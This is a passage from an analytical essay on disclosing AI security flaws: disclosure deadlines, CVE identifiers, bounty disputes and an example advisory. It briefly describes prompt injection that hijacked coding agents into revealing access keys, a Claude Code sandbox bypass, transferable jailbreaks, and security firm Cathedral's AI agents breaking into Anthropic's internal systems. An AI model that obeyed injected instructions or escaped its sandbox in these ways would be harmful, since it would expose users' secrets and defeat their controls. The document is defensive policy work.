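| Fewer permissions | Assume the attack succeeds and list what the agent can still reach | Which tools and data the company removed, and which remain |
| Filter or added instructions | Try wordings that the people who built the filter have not seen | That the cause remains, and how often the attack still works |
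| Retraining | Run the same tests on the new model, and check that it still answers ordinary requests | Which model version has the change, and what protects users until its release |
| Accepted risk | Check that users see a warning before they turn the feature on | The reason, the date of the next review, and that the reporter may publish |

For an agent, removing permissions is the easiest of these measures to verify, because the result does not depend on how the model reacts to particular wording. If the agent has no access to a key, no prompt can make it reveal the key. However, removing permissions may make the agent less useful. Many companies will need to combine several measures, for example by removing a permission today and retraining the model later.

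### Checking the fix

Even an ordinary code patch can miss the cause. In October 2026 IBM published flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. One let an anonymous visitor get a session with full administrator rights. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that earlier fixes had shortened the life of the login tokens but still let anonymous visitors get them. Repeating the original attack after those fixes would have shown that it still worked.

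Filters and retrained models need many more tests. By the same arithmetic as in triage, an attack that fails 60 times in a row after a fix could still succeed almost 5% of the time. It takes 299 failures in a row to be confident that the rate is below 1%.

Those tests also cover only the wordings the tester tried. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore reserves the right to withhold some of its attack inputs from the developer. A reporter with 40 wordings could send 30 and keep ten. If the company blocks all 30 but eight of the ten it never saw still work, it has mostly blocked particular wordings, and the method still works.

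The company should keep the reporter's tests and run them before every release, because a later change to the model or the server can undo the fix. Lovable accidentally undid a fix this way in February 2026, and a test that tried to open another user's chat would have detected the mistake that day.

### Dozens of flaws around one protocol

Some flaws need repairs at many companies, such as the vulnerabilities around the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that the security firm Alt Security described in November 2026. Matthews reports that developers had fixed the five that the firm identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately remained unfixed.

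One of the five appears to be in a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), three in a tool that connects assistants to software repositories, and one in the open-source platform Ruflo. AWS handled its part well. It published a bulletin on 27 October, in which it told users to upgrade and thanked Yuval Elbar, the researcher who had reported the flaw.

Alt Security's co-founder, Noa Hen, said that the flaws came mainly from how developers had implemented the protocol, so changing the protocol would not repair them and each developer has to correct its own code. Elbar said that finding the flaws took three days once the team used AI to speed up the search. The coverage does not include how long the unfixed reports had been waiting, so it is too early to call their recipients slow.

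Unrelated organisations can also make the same mistake. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin says that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city all fixed the same flaw in their MCP servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). The flaw lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses that the outsider cannot reach directly.

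A patch to shared code can help everyone who uses it, but users may also have to change their own code or settings. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories about its official kit for developers who write in TypeScript, a programming language. For three of them, installing the update had no effect until developers made such changes, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). One of those three flaws could cause a response meant for one client to go to another. An advisory that only said "install version 2.3.0" would have left developers wrongly thinking they were safe.

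The revision of the Model Context Protocol due in July 2026 removed several risks and required a stricter standard for authorising access. But the internet company Akamai warned that it also made developers responsible for more of the security and created some new ways to attack, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026).

Some software no longer has a maintainer to fix it. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers because those servers appear in the agents' training data. An advisory about abandoned software should tell people to remove it rather than wait for a patch, and the makers of coding agents should block their agents from installing it automatically.

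### App makers, model suppliers and rival models

The shop in the earlier example, whose chatbot runs on another company's model, can require a person to approve refunds from the day it confirms a flaw. When it forwards the report to the supplier, it should include the model version and the test results. The supplier should warn other customers whose products are exposed in the same way.

Each affected product also needs its own public record, because customers look up the product they use and may not know which components it contains. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* has separate entries for the products affected by the flaws the company found around MCP. The entry for LiteLLM, which connects apps to models from many suppliers, includes a CVE identifier and the first fixed version.

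A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on a rival's, even when the companies share no code. Ruth Appel, one of the researchers behind the proposed AI Disclosure Coordination Center, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that models with similar training data or designs can have the same flaws. The first company to learn of a flaw has little commercial reason to warn its competitors.

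A coordinator can warn other companies, but those it tells later have less time to respond before the problem becomes public. When CERT/CC published its notice about two jailbreaks in April 2025, the first companies it told had had 50 days to respond, while X had had only 17.

### One report sent to many companies

A researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to reduce this to one form. It uses the reporter's answers to suggest which company policies the flaw may violate and who should know about it. It then produces a standard report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter chooses who receives it.

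CERT/CC is one possible recipient of these reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff review them and can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers.

Longpre and colleagues designed the tool with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions by submitting real flaws they had found, and the team changed confusing terms and added missing options. These tests are reasonable evidence that people can use the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

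When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Reporters had to download the report and send it to the others themselves, so the tool mainly saved them from rewriting it for each organisation.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. As a result, it cannot detect when ten people report the same flaw or when a company has ignored a report for two months. Longpre and colleagues also see a risk that people could abuse the delivery system, and that small developers may not be able to afford to connect their software to it.

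### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an institution to do this follow-up for jailbreaks. In the first of their two proposed stages, each developer would keep a public reporting route open all year, with the published rubric and independent appeals that the pair also want for bounties. If a company overruled the independent expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, which would be counted in published statistics. Companies would also regularly share jailbreaks and defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have already agreed to exchange such information.

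The second stage is an independent clearing house. It would check who the reporters are, grade their findings by a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem before the reporter could publish. The clearing house would also pay bounties from company contributions and publish how long it took to fix each model.

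Gleave has seen why a common standard might help. His non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. He says they listen to its findings but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He also has a stake in such a standard, since an organisation like his could do some of the grading.

Under the proposal, companies would fund the bounties, but it doesn't specify who would pay the staff. If the clearing house received 50 reports a week and spent three hours on each, it would need four full-time employees just for triage. It would also need biologists and other specialists to judge whether dangerous answers were accurate. Large AI companies can easily afford this, but a body that depends on their money might hesitate to grade them harshly. A fixed contribution for several years would reduce that pressure.

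Leaks are a harder problem. If the clearing house sends a jailbreak to 12 recipients, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. The clearing house could test the jailbreak first and send the full text only to companies whose models fail. It should delete the models' dangerous answers once specialists have graded them. It would still hold more unfixed jailbreaks than any single company, a risk FLARE-AI avoids by storing nothing.

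Companies may also not want to take part in a clearing house. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue its developer for negligence. A dated notice from the clearing house would be such a record. The clearing house's main leverage would be that it could publish when a company does not respond, as CERT/CC already does for software.

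### How long to wait before publishing

The usual disclosure deadline in software is 90 days. AI companies now set their own deadlines for flaws they find in other people's software, and one of those deadlines is much shorter.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline for vulnerabilities Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. Transluce has different rules for security vulnerabilities and for what it calls behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or harmful responses to people in a mental health crisis.

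| Policy | Normal time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | |
| Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw; 14 extra days if the maintainer is making progress |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit; usually waits for consent | Attackers are using the flaw, or the recipient is unreachable or not acting diligently |
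| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | At most 60 days | Longer by agreement if the developer is trying to fix it |
| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Decided case by case, possibly with no advance notice | |

If Anthropic reports a critical flaw to a small open-source project on 4 January 2027 and gets no answer, it will try to involve an outside coordinator on 19 January and can publish on 3 February. Under the old rule, it would have waited until 4 April. If the project answers and asks for more time, the deadline can move to 17 February. After a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

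The best argument for a shorter deadline is that AI has made flaws easier to find. If Claude can find one, an attacker with a similar model may soon find it too, so keeping it private protects users for less time than it used to. But AI has not given volunteer maintainers more time to fix flaws. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of them and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 12%.

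Those figures suggest that many projects are struggling, though they don't show that the other 88% would miss a 30-day deadline, since Anthropic sent some of the reports only days earlier. Under its policy, Anthropic tries to help by offering patches where it can and agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. OpenAI's approach is easier on maintainers, but users may keep running vulnerable software without knowing it.

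Transluce sensibly treats behavioural flaws separately from security vulnerabilities. It counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do harm with it, and a specific technical fix is feasible. The most serious jailbreaks qualify. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, keeping the flaw secret would do little to stop attackers, and the developer may not know how to fix it. Telling the public at once could help people choose a different chatbot. The weakness is that Transluce alone decides which rules apply, so a company might learn from a newspaper about a flaw it could have fixed in a week.

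Transluce may also skip the advance notice for developers that offer no safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Companies therefore have a practical reason to offer safe harbour if they want to hear about their security flaws before the public does.

### What the same companies promise reporters

OpenAI and Anthropic keep more control over publication when they receive a report than when they send one. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It asks reporters to keep a vulnerability private while it works on a fix, and agrees on a publication date only once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. It sets no deadline for either. But when OpenAI reports a vulnerability to another company, it may publish without consent if that company has not acted diligently.

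Anthropic will give the maintainers of other software 30 days for a severe flaw. In its own bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before they publish.

A company could defend the difference by pointing out that retraining a model is slow. That is a good reason for more time on some model flaws, but not on flaws in a website or an agent's permissions. Companies can often repair those on their own servers within hours. They should accept at least the deadline they set for volunteers. A fair clause would be:

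> You may publish 30 days after reporting a severe vulnerability, or 45 days after reporting any other. We may ask once for 14 more days and will tell you what we still have to do. If a full repair requires retraining a model, we will use this time to limit the damage. We will also agree with you on which details should stay private until the new model is out.

For each finding, Anthropic's public dashboard also lists a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Hashes would also help with disputes over who found a flaw first. A company could publish them for flaws its own staff find in its products. If it later closed an outsider's report as a duplicate of an internal finding, it could prove that it had known first. Reporters could also publish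 a hash on the day they send a report, although this would not prove that the company received it.

### When a flaw gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier lets security software check whether a customer is running a vulnerable version. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. To get one, a flaw must also be exploitable and important.

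This is mostly sensible, because customers cannot update a company's servers. But customers may still need to know about a server flaw, for example to replace a password that was visible for two months. A company can tell them in an ordinary advisory without a CVE identifier.

A more serious gap in OpenAI's policy is that it covers only vulnerabilities found outside the company's standard internal security processes. If OpenAI's staff find a dangerous flaw in a program that customers have installed, the policy does not promise an identifier, even though those customers need the update just as much as if an outsider had found the flaw.

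The rules for assigning CVE identifiers to AI flaws are still developing. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the system, a working group has drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get an identifier. The group thinks most problems arise in the applications built around models. Disagreements about intended behaviour also affect identifiers. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists one for Claude Code that the assigning organisation later rejected. The public reason was that the program's help text described the behaviour and warned users about it.

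AI companies may soon assign many more CVE identifiers to flaws in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that would let them do this. A person must validate each finding, and the software's maker gets the first chance to choose who assigns the identifier. If nobody has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can, unless the maker already belongs to the programme. Any public disclosure that meets the programme's criteria should get an identifier regardless of severity, which is a stricter rule than OpenAI applies to its own products.

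### Guan's complaint and the companies' answers

Anthropic paid Guan $100, Google paid him $1,337 and GitHub paid him $500 for the three hijacked agents. None of the companies assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. He told Lyons in April 2026 that some users had set their systems to keep running a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable". None of the companies answered her questions.

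Anthropic's handling is the hardest to defend, because it rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Its documentation warned users, but someone who had installed the tool months earlier had no reason to read that page again. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* suggests that the companies stayed quiet partly because there is no established framework for disclosing such flaws. That explains some uncertainty about CVE identifiers, but a company can tell its users to replace their keys without such a framework.

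OpenAI's distinction between distributed software and servers would have divided the three cases into two groups. Users run particular versions of Anthropic's and Google's tools in their own projects, so an identifier would have helped them. GitHub's agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so a plain advisory might have been enough.

Guan complained again in May, about a flaw in the sandbox that limits which websites Claude Code can contact. An attacker could use it to get around a user's list of permitted sites. This time Anthropic responded, telling SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its own team had found the flaw and released the fix on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. It closed his report as a duplicate.

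A spokesperson added that anyone could view the change in the public code (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*). Guan did not dispute the dates but objected that Anthropic had published no advisory, CVE identifier or release note about a hole that had been open for more than five months. He considers identifiers optional but says "the advisory is a must".

Anthropic had good grounds to call the report a duplicate, since the fix was already public. But the researcher also had a point, because very few customers read code changes, while attackers can study them to find the flaw in the old version. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, stepped in with *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, which told users to update and cited press coverage.

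An earlier flaw in the same sandbox caused a setting that should have blocked every connection to allow them all. Its CVE identifier was for a software library inside Claude Code. Guan asked for a second identifier for Claude Code itself, and Anthropic refused because the cause was in the library. That reason is technically accurate, but many Claude Code users have never heard of the library. Anthropic could have kept one identifier and named both products in an advisory.

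Anthropic's practice has since changed. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 the company gained the authority to assign CVE identifiers. In August, researchers showed new attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic assigned an identifier for the flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). Guan's complaints may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic was also reporting thousands of flaws in other people's software, which gave it its own reasons to want the authority.

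An advisory for a flaw like the first one Guan found can be short and need not explain the attack:

> Versions 3.0 to 3.6 of Review Agent could follow instructions in comments written by strangers and reveal the access keys stored with it. Version 3.7, released on 4 May, no longer has access to those keys. The agent may still follow such instructions, so do not give it other secrets. If you used an earlier version on a public project after 10 January, replace your keys and check whether anyone else has used them. [Name] reported this flaw on 2 April, and its CVE identifier is [number].

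## When company and reporter disagree in public

Guan and Anthropic argued about advisories and identifiers for the flaw. In other disputes, the company talks mainly about the person who reported it. This is sometimes justified, because some reporters are extortionists and others exaggerate to sell a product. But a company often has to respond before it knows the reporter's motives.

### What companies accuse reporters of

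A company can attack the reporter's motive or honesty, accuse them of breaking the law, or deny that a problem exists. Different evidence settles each claim.

| What the company attacks | Typical wording | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | "This is blackmail" | Eurostar's remark to Pen Test Partners | The reporter's messages, in full |
| Legality | "They hacked us" or "They broke our rules" | Missouri's governor and a newspaper, 2021 | The published rules and the server logs |
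| Honesty | "The research is fake" | Perplexity and SquareX, 2025 | Someone else repeating the test |
| Existence of a problem | "There was no breach" | Lovable's first statement | Records of who could see the data and who did |

The Missouri case, which did not involve AI, shows how quickly a government can go from planning to thank someone for reporting a flaw to accusing them of a crime. A reporter at the St. Louis Post-Dispatch noticed that a state website included teachers' Social Security numbers in the page code it sent to every visitor's browser. The newspaper told the state and held its story until officials had taken the page down. Officials drafted a statement thanking the reporter, but Governor Mike Parson instead called him a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

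"There was no breach" sounds less personal than the other accusations, though it still implies the reporter is wrong. The two sides often mean different things by "breach". A company may mean that nobody broke in, or that it has no evidence of misuse, while the reporter means strangers could read the data. It is clearer to say what people could see and between which dates.

### Perplexity and SquareX

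Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. In November 2025 SquareX, which sells browser security, announced that Comet had a hidden interface through which Perplexity's built-in extensions could run programs on the user's computer. Browsers normally prevent extensions from doing this. SquareX demonstrated the danger by disguising a malicious extension as one of Perplexity's and using it to start ransomware.

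A Perplexity spokesperson called SquareX's work "fake security research". He said the demonstration worked only if the user switched on developer mode and installed the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asks for consent before it sets up a local tool. SquareX replied that outside researchers had repeated the attack, and that an unannounced update to Comet had since blocked it.

SquareX and Perplexity also disagreed about the report itself, though they may have been describing the same email. SquareX said it had written to Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. Perplexity said it had received a link to a document it could not open and had asked for access, but got no reply.

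Perplexity had a reasonable objection about probability. Anyone who can persuade a user to turn on developer mode and install an extension has already completed much of the attack, which would have lowered the flaw's rating on Google's older grid. But "fake" suggests that the attack does not work, and Perplexity was explaining what someone had to do to make it work. The update doesn't prove that Perplexity considered the flaw serious, because companies also remove features as a precaution. SquareX sells protection against this kind of attack, so it had a commercial reason to describe the danger broadly.

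Perplexity could have made the same objection without the accusation: "The attack works if a user turns on developer mode and installs a malicious extension. We have switched off the interface while we review it."

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported through Anthropic's bounty programme that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents had entered business systems for sales, human resources and IT. They had not broken into the AI model, and Cathedral did not claim they had.

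The agents got in through flaws in software that other companies supply to Anthropic. Cathedral says it could reach data including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of systems, with data that included business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or Claude users' conversations.

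The repair seems to have gone well, but the two companies disagree about almost everything else. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article, Cathedral also notified the suppliers and did not name them publicly. Anthropic closed the paths, briefed federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes.

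Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours for the hack. Logan Graham, a cybersecurity lead at Anthropic, answered on X that it took "several days", according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026). By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before it turned to the suppliers' tools. Cathedral may be counting only the time from that point, while Graham counts the whole effort. If so, the two figures are evidence that Anthropic had defended its own software fairly well but was much more exposed through its suppliers.

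Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, thought Anthropic was playing down the hack. The statement doesn't make clear whether anyone acted on the alerts. The monitoring worked if staff were already investigating when the report arrived, but it didn't help much if they looked at the alerts only afterwards. The word "some" also implies that the monitoring missed the rest of the activity.

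Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the test as part of an authorised programme, which Anthropic disputes.

Graham's objection has some merit, because Cathedral may have needed the suppliers' consent regardless of Anthropic's rules. But criminals ignore the scope of a bounty, so Anthropic needs to know about a path to its salary records no matter who wrote the software. Its rules allow a small payment when another company has to fix the flaw. Anthropic could reasonably welcome the report without paying Cathedral the full rate.

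Anthropic's most serious charge is that Cathedral did not report everything it did. A company that doesn't know what an intruder did cannot tell which passwords to replace or whom to warn. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. That answers a slightly different accusation, because a firm can access very little data and still leave some of its activity out of its report. The press accounts don't identify what Cathedral supposedly left out, so outsiders cannot judge whether the charge is true.

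In its draft, Cathedral called the findings "a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic said this overstated the implications for national security. An unnamed Trump administration official sided with Cathedral, telling the Post that if a new start-up could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, also reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles with outside applications that connect to its systems, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His assessment seems about right. Salary records and chat messages are much less sensitive than model weights, but 凤凰网 reports that some of the Slack messages were about advanced AI models, which would interest a competitor or a foreign government.

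Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral's founders are four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and want to sell AI-driven cyber operations to the US government. The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* reports that one of them, Gavin Kliger, now Cathedral's chief executive, was involved in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic over military use of Claude. On 2 November, a week after the Post's story, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. Kliger said in the announcement that OpenAI was "setting an important example". Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut and had a strong interest in looking secure.

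These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are false. Cathedral may have wanted to embarrass Anthropic, but it did find a real vulnerability, which Anthropic confirmed.

Anthropic responded much better than Lovable did in its first statement, because Anthropic confirmed the access and specified what the researchers had and had not reached. Anthropic's accusations would be more convincing if it named the rule Cathedral broke and described the missing activity in general terms, which it could do without identifying a supplier.

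After the first week of coverage, the two companies had not identified the suppliers or the flaws, and the report that started the argument was still a draft. It was also unclear how much data Cathedral had copied and whether it had deleted the copies. An independent reviewer could settle much of this by comparing Anthropic's server logs with the logs of Cathedral's agents, if Cathedral kept them.

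### When a company is right to object

The clearest case is a demand for payment in return for silence. In late 2016 two intruders used stolen login details to access Uber's code on GitHub, where they found a key to its cloud storage. They downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, then emailed Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, and demanded a six-figure sum.

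Uber paid the intruders who had stolen its data $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty on HackerOne, although the programme's usual maximum was $10,000. The intruders signed non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had not taken any data. Uber told neither its customers nor the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an earlier breach at the company. A new chief executive disclosed the payment in November 2017. The intruders later pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

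Some legitimate bounties also come with a non-disclosure agreement. They differ from extortion because the company sets the terms before anyone starts testing, and the researcher can decline them. Uber's intruders set their own price when they already had the data. Uber then made things worse by recording the payment as a bounty, which hid the theft from the people whose details the intruders had taken.

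Uber made the mistake of describing extortionists as researchers, which is the opposite of treating researchers as adversaries. A company that calls every difficult reporter an extortionist will find it harder to recognise a real one.

A company can also object when a researcher takes more data than is needed to prove a flaw. In 2015 Wesley Wineberg reported that he could run his own code on a server belonging to Instagram, which Facebook owned. Facebook offered him $2,500. He also used keys he had found on the server to download files from Instagram's storage. Stamos, then Facebook's security chief, objected that the bounty program did not permit this. He called the head of a security firm where Wineberg worked as a contractor, and Wineberg took the call as a threat.

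Stamos was right about the files, because Wineberg had already proved the flaw by running code on the server. Calling the firm was a mistake, because it turned a dispute about what Wineberg had downloaded and whether he still had it into one about his livelihood. Stamos's view of Cathedral is more credible because he has been on the company's side of a similar argument.

A company has weaker grounds for complaining about publicity. Alt Security took its findings about the Model Context Protocol to Newsweek within days of Anthropic's stock market debut, and the headline referred to flaws in "Anthropic tech". Matthews notes in the article that the researchers had not reported a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Alt Security had kept the unfixed flaws private. A security firm that wants attention does users no harm if it handles the details this carefully. The company should correct any exaggeration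 without questioning the firm's motives.

### Telling a deadline from a threat

Companies use the words "blackmail" and "extortion" more broadly than the law does. In England, blackmail requires an unwarranted demand with menaces (roughly, threats), made to gain money or other property or to make someone lose it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers attempts to extort money or another thing of value by threatening to damage a computer or to reveal information taken from it without authorisation. A researcher who asks a company to reply to an email, or to fix a flaw by June, is not asking for money or property.

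Three questions separate most deadlines from most threats:

1. Does the reporter demand money or another benefit, such as a contract or a job?
2. Would the reporter publish anyway, whether or not the company provided it?
3. Has the reporter kept other people's data?

| Case | Benefit demanded | Publication regardless | Other people's data kept | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen Test Partners and Eurostar | None reported | Yes, even after fixes | No sign of it | No threat |
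| Anthropic's notices to software maintainers | None | Yes | No sign of it | Deadline |
| Uber's intruders | A six-figure sum | No, they were selling their silence | Yes | Extortion |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | None reported | Apparently, since its report reached the press after the repair | Unclear | No threat, but a dispute about conduct |

Anthropic both receives disclosure deadlines and sets them for maintainers of other software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that some severe flaws Anthropic had reported were already past the old 90-day limit, and that the company was giving the maintainers 30 more days before it published. Anthropic asks for nothing in return, takes its dates from a public policy, and offers to work out a different schedule for flaws that cannot be fixed so quickly, though a volunteer who had never heard of coordinated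 disclosure might find such a deadline frightening.

A reporter can offer to delay publication if the company is working on a fix, because the delay helps users, but offering to cancel publication for a fee helps only the reporter and the company.

A message is not a threat just because it asks about money. Many people who find a flaw reasonably want to know whether the company pays for reports. Some send trivial findings to hundreds of companies in the hope of a reward, which is annoying, but a company can just say no. If the company is unsure whether a message is a threat, it should find out what the reporter will do if it pays nothing. A reporter who would publish on the same date either way is setting a deadline rather than making a threat.

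A dispute over an unpaid bounty is harder to classify. Suppose a company closes a report as invalid, and the researcher writes, "Pay me the $5,000 you owe me or I'll publish." The researcher may be owed the money, but offering silence in exchange for it creates a legal risk. The researcher would be much safer appealing the payment decision in one message and, in another, announcing a publication date that will not change if the appeal succeeds.

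A company asks whether a reporter has kept any data partly because that data gives the reporter leverage. The company can remove the danger of a flaw being published by fixing it, but someone who has kept 10,000 customer records can still publish them after the fix. The company cannot easily verify a promise to delete the records, so it has to ask early and compare the answer with its own logs.

### Two replies to the same message

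Often the first message doesn't contain enough to answer the three questions. Suppose the shop from the earlier example, whose chatbot can look up orders, receives this on 2 June:

> I can read other people's orders through your chat assistant. I told you on 6 May and got nothing back. I have screenshots. This goes on my blog on 30 June. Do you pay for this?

The message mentions customer data, a publication date and money within a few lines. A worried manager might answer:

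> You have accessed our systems without permission and are threatening to publish confidential information unless we pay you. This is extortion. Delete all our data today and confirm in writing that you will not publish anything. We have instructed our lawyers and are contacting the police.

The reporter never said that publication depended on payment, so the shop is accusing them of something they may not have meant. The shop also doesn't ask how the attack works, so customers' orders are still exposed. The reporter may get scared and delete the screenshots, which are the best evidence of whose orders were visible, or get angry and publish that evening with the shop's letter at the top of the post. Either way, they will probably stop answering questions.

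The accusation doesn't help much against a real extortionist either, who already knows they are committing a crime and now learns that the shop is alarmed and hasn't found the flaw.

A factual reply would be longer:

> Thank you for telling us. I run product security here, and your report is number 3107. We should have answered your message of 6 May, and I am sorry that we didn't. We have turned off the assistant's access to orders while we investigate. Please send me the steps you followed and roughly when you followed them. How many customers' orders did you see, and what have you saved apart from the screenshots? Please don't open any more orders. Please keep the screenshots private for now, and delete them when I confirm that we have what we need. We don't pay for reports. We won't take legal action over testing that followed our policy, which I have attached. You are free to publish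 your findings on 30 June, without customers' details. I will write by 9 June to tell you what we have found and whether we need to ask you for more time.

A good-faith reporter can answer all of this in ten minutes, and the shop then knows what to fix and which customers are affected. Refusing to pay also tests the reporter's intentions. If they reply, "Fine, here are the steps," there was no threat. If they reply, "Then I want $20,000 or I post the orders," the shop has an explicit demand in writing.

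The shop does not have to know on the first day whether the sender is honest. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages like this come from clumsy but honest people and five from extortionists. Accusing everyone would offend the 95 and give the five no new information. The factual reply requires an apology and some politeness towards five extortionists, whom the shop can still report to the police a day later.

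If the demand becomes explicit, the shop should keep every message, bring in a lawyer and the police, and continue fixing the flaw. It also has to decide whether to notify customers and regulators. Under EU data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That duty applies even if the intruder turns out to be friendly or the company calls the payment a bounty.

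A lawyer should approve the sentence about legal action in advance so that legal review doesn't delay the first reply. Whoever speaks to the press should work from the same facts as the person writing to the reporter, because the reporter can publish the emails if the company thanks them in private and calls them a hacker in a newspaper.

### How reporters can avoid being misread

Reporters can prevent many of these misunderstandings, though an honest one shouldn't need perfect manners to get a reply.

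Researchers should send the first message through the published channel and give the original date and reference number in every later one. The findings should be in the message itself or in an attachment that anyone at the company can open. If SquareX did send a link that Perplexity could not open, a plain-text summary would have avoided half the argument.

A publication date is least alarming if the reporter gives it in the first message, along with the policy it comes from. A date first mentioned after a month of silence looks like an escalation, even if the reporter planned it from the start. The reporter should raise payment separately. If the company has a bounty program, its rules determine how much it pays. If it doesn't, the reporter can ask about payment after the company has accepted the finding. Firms that sell security services should say so but not offer them in the report,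 because describing a vulnerability and then quoting a price to fix it looks like extortion.

Reporters should also keep a timestamped record of what they did and tell the company about all of it, including failed attempts. This is especially important for people who use AI agents, which can move through several systems before anyone reads their output. The operator should give the agents a list of permitted systems beforehand and have them stop when they reach anything else. Cathedral could have asked Anthropic for permission when it turned from Anthropic's own software to the suppliers' tools. Anthropic might have said no, but the two would have argued about scope before the agents reached salary information.

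A few sentences in the first message can answer all three questions about threats:

> I am reporting this under your disclosure policy. I saw two orders that were not mine, saved one screenshot with the customer's details blacked out, and stopped there. I am not asking for payment. I plan to publish on 14 September whether or not you reply, but I will move the date if you are working on a fix and tell me when you expect to finish.

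## What disputes do to trust and to regulation

Security researchers often argue that a company that ignores or threatens one reporter discourages others, so flaws they would have reported stay open to attackers. Legal threats have led some researchers to drop projects or keep findings to themselves, which supports part of this argument. There is less evidence about the effect of ignoring reports, and very little of the research concerns AI products.

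### How researchers react to legal threats

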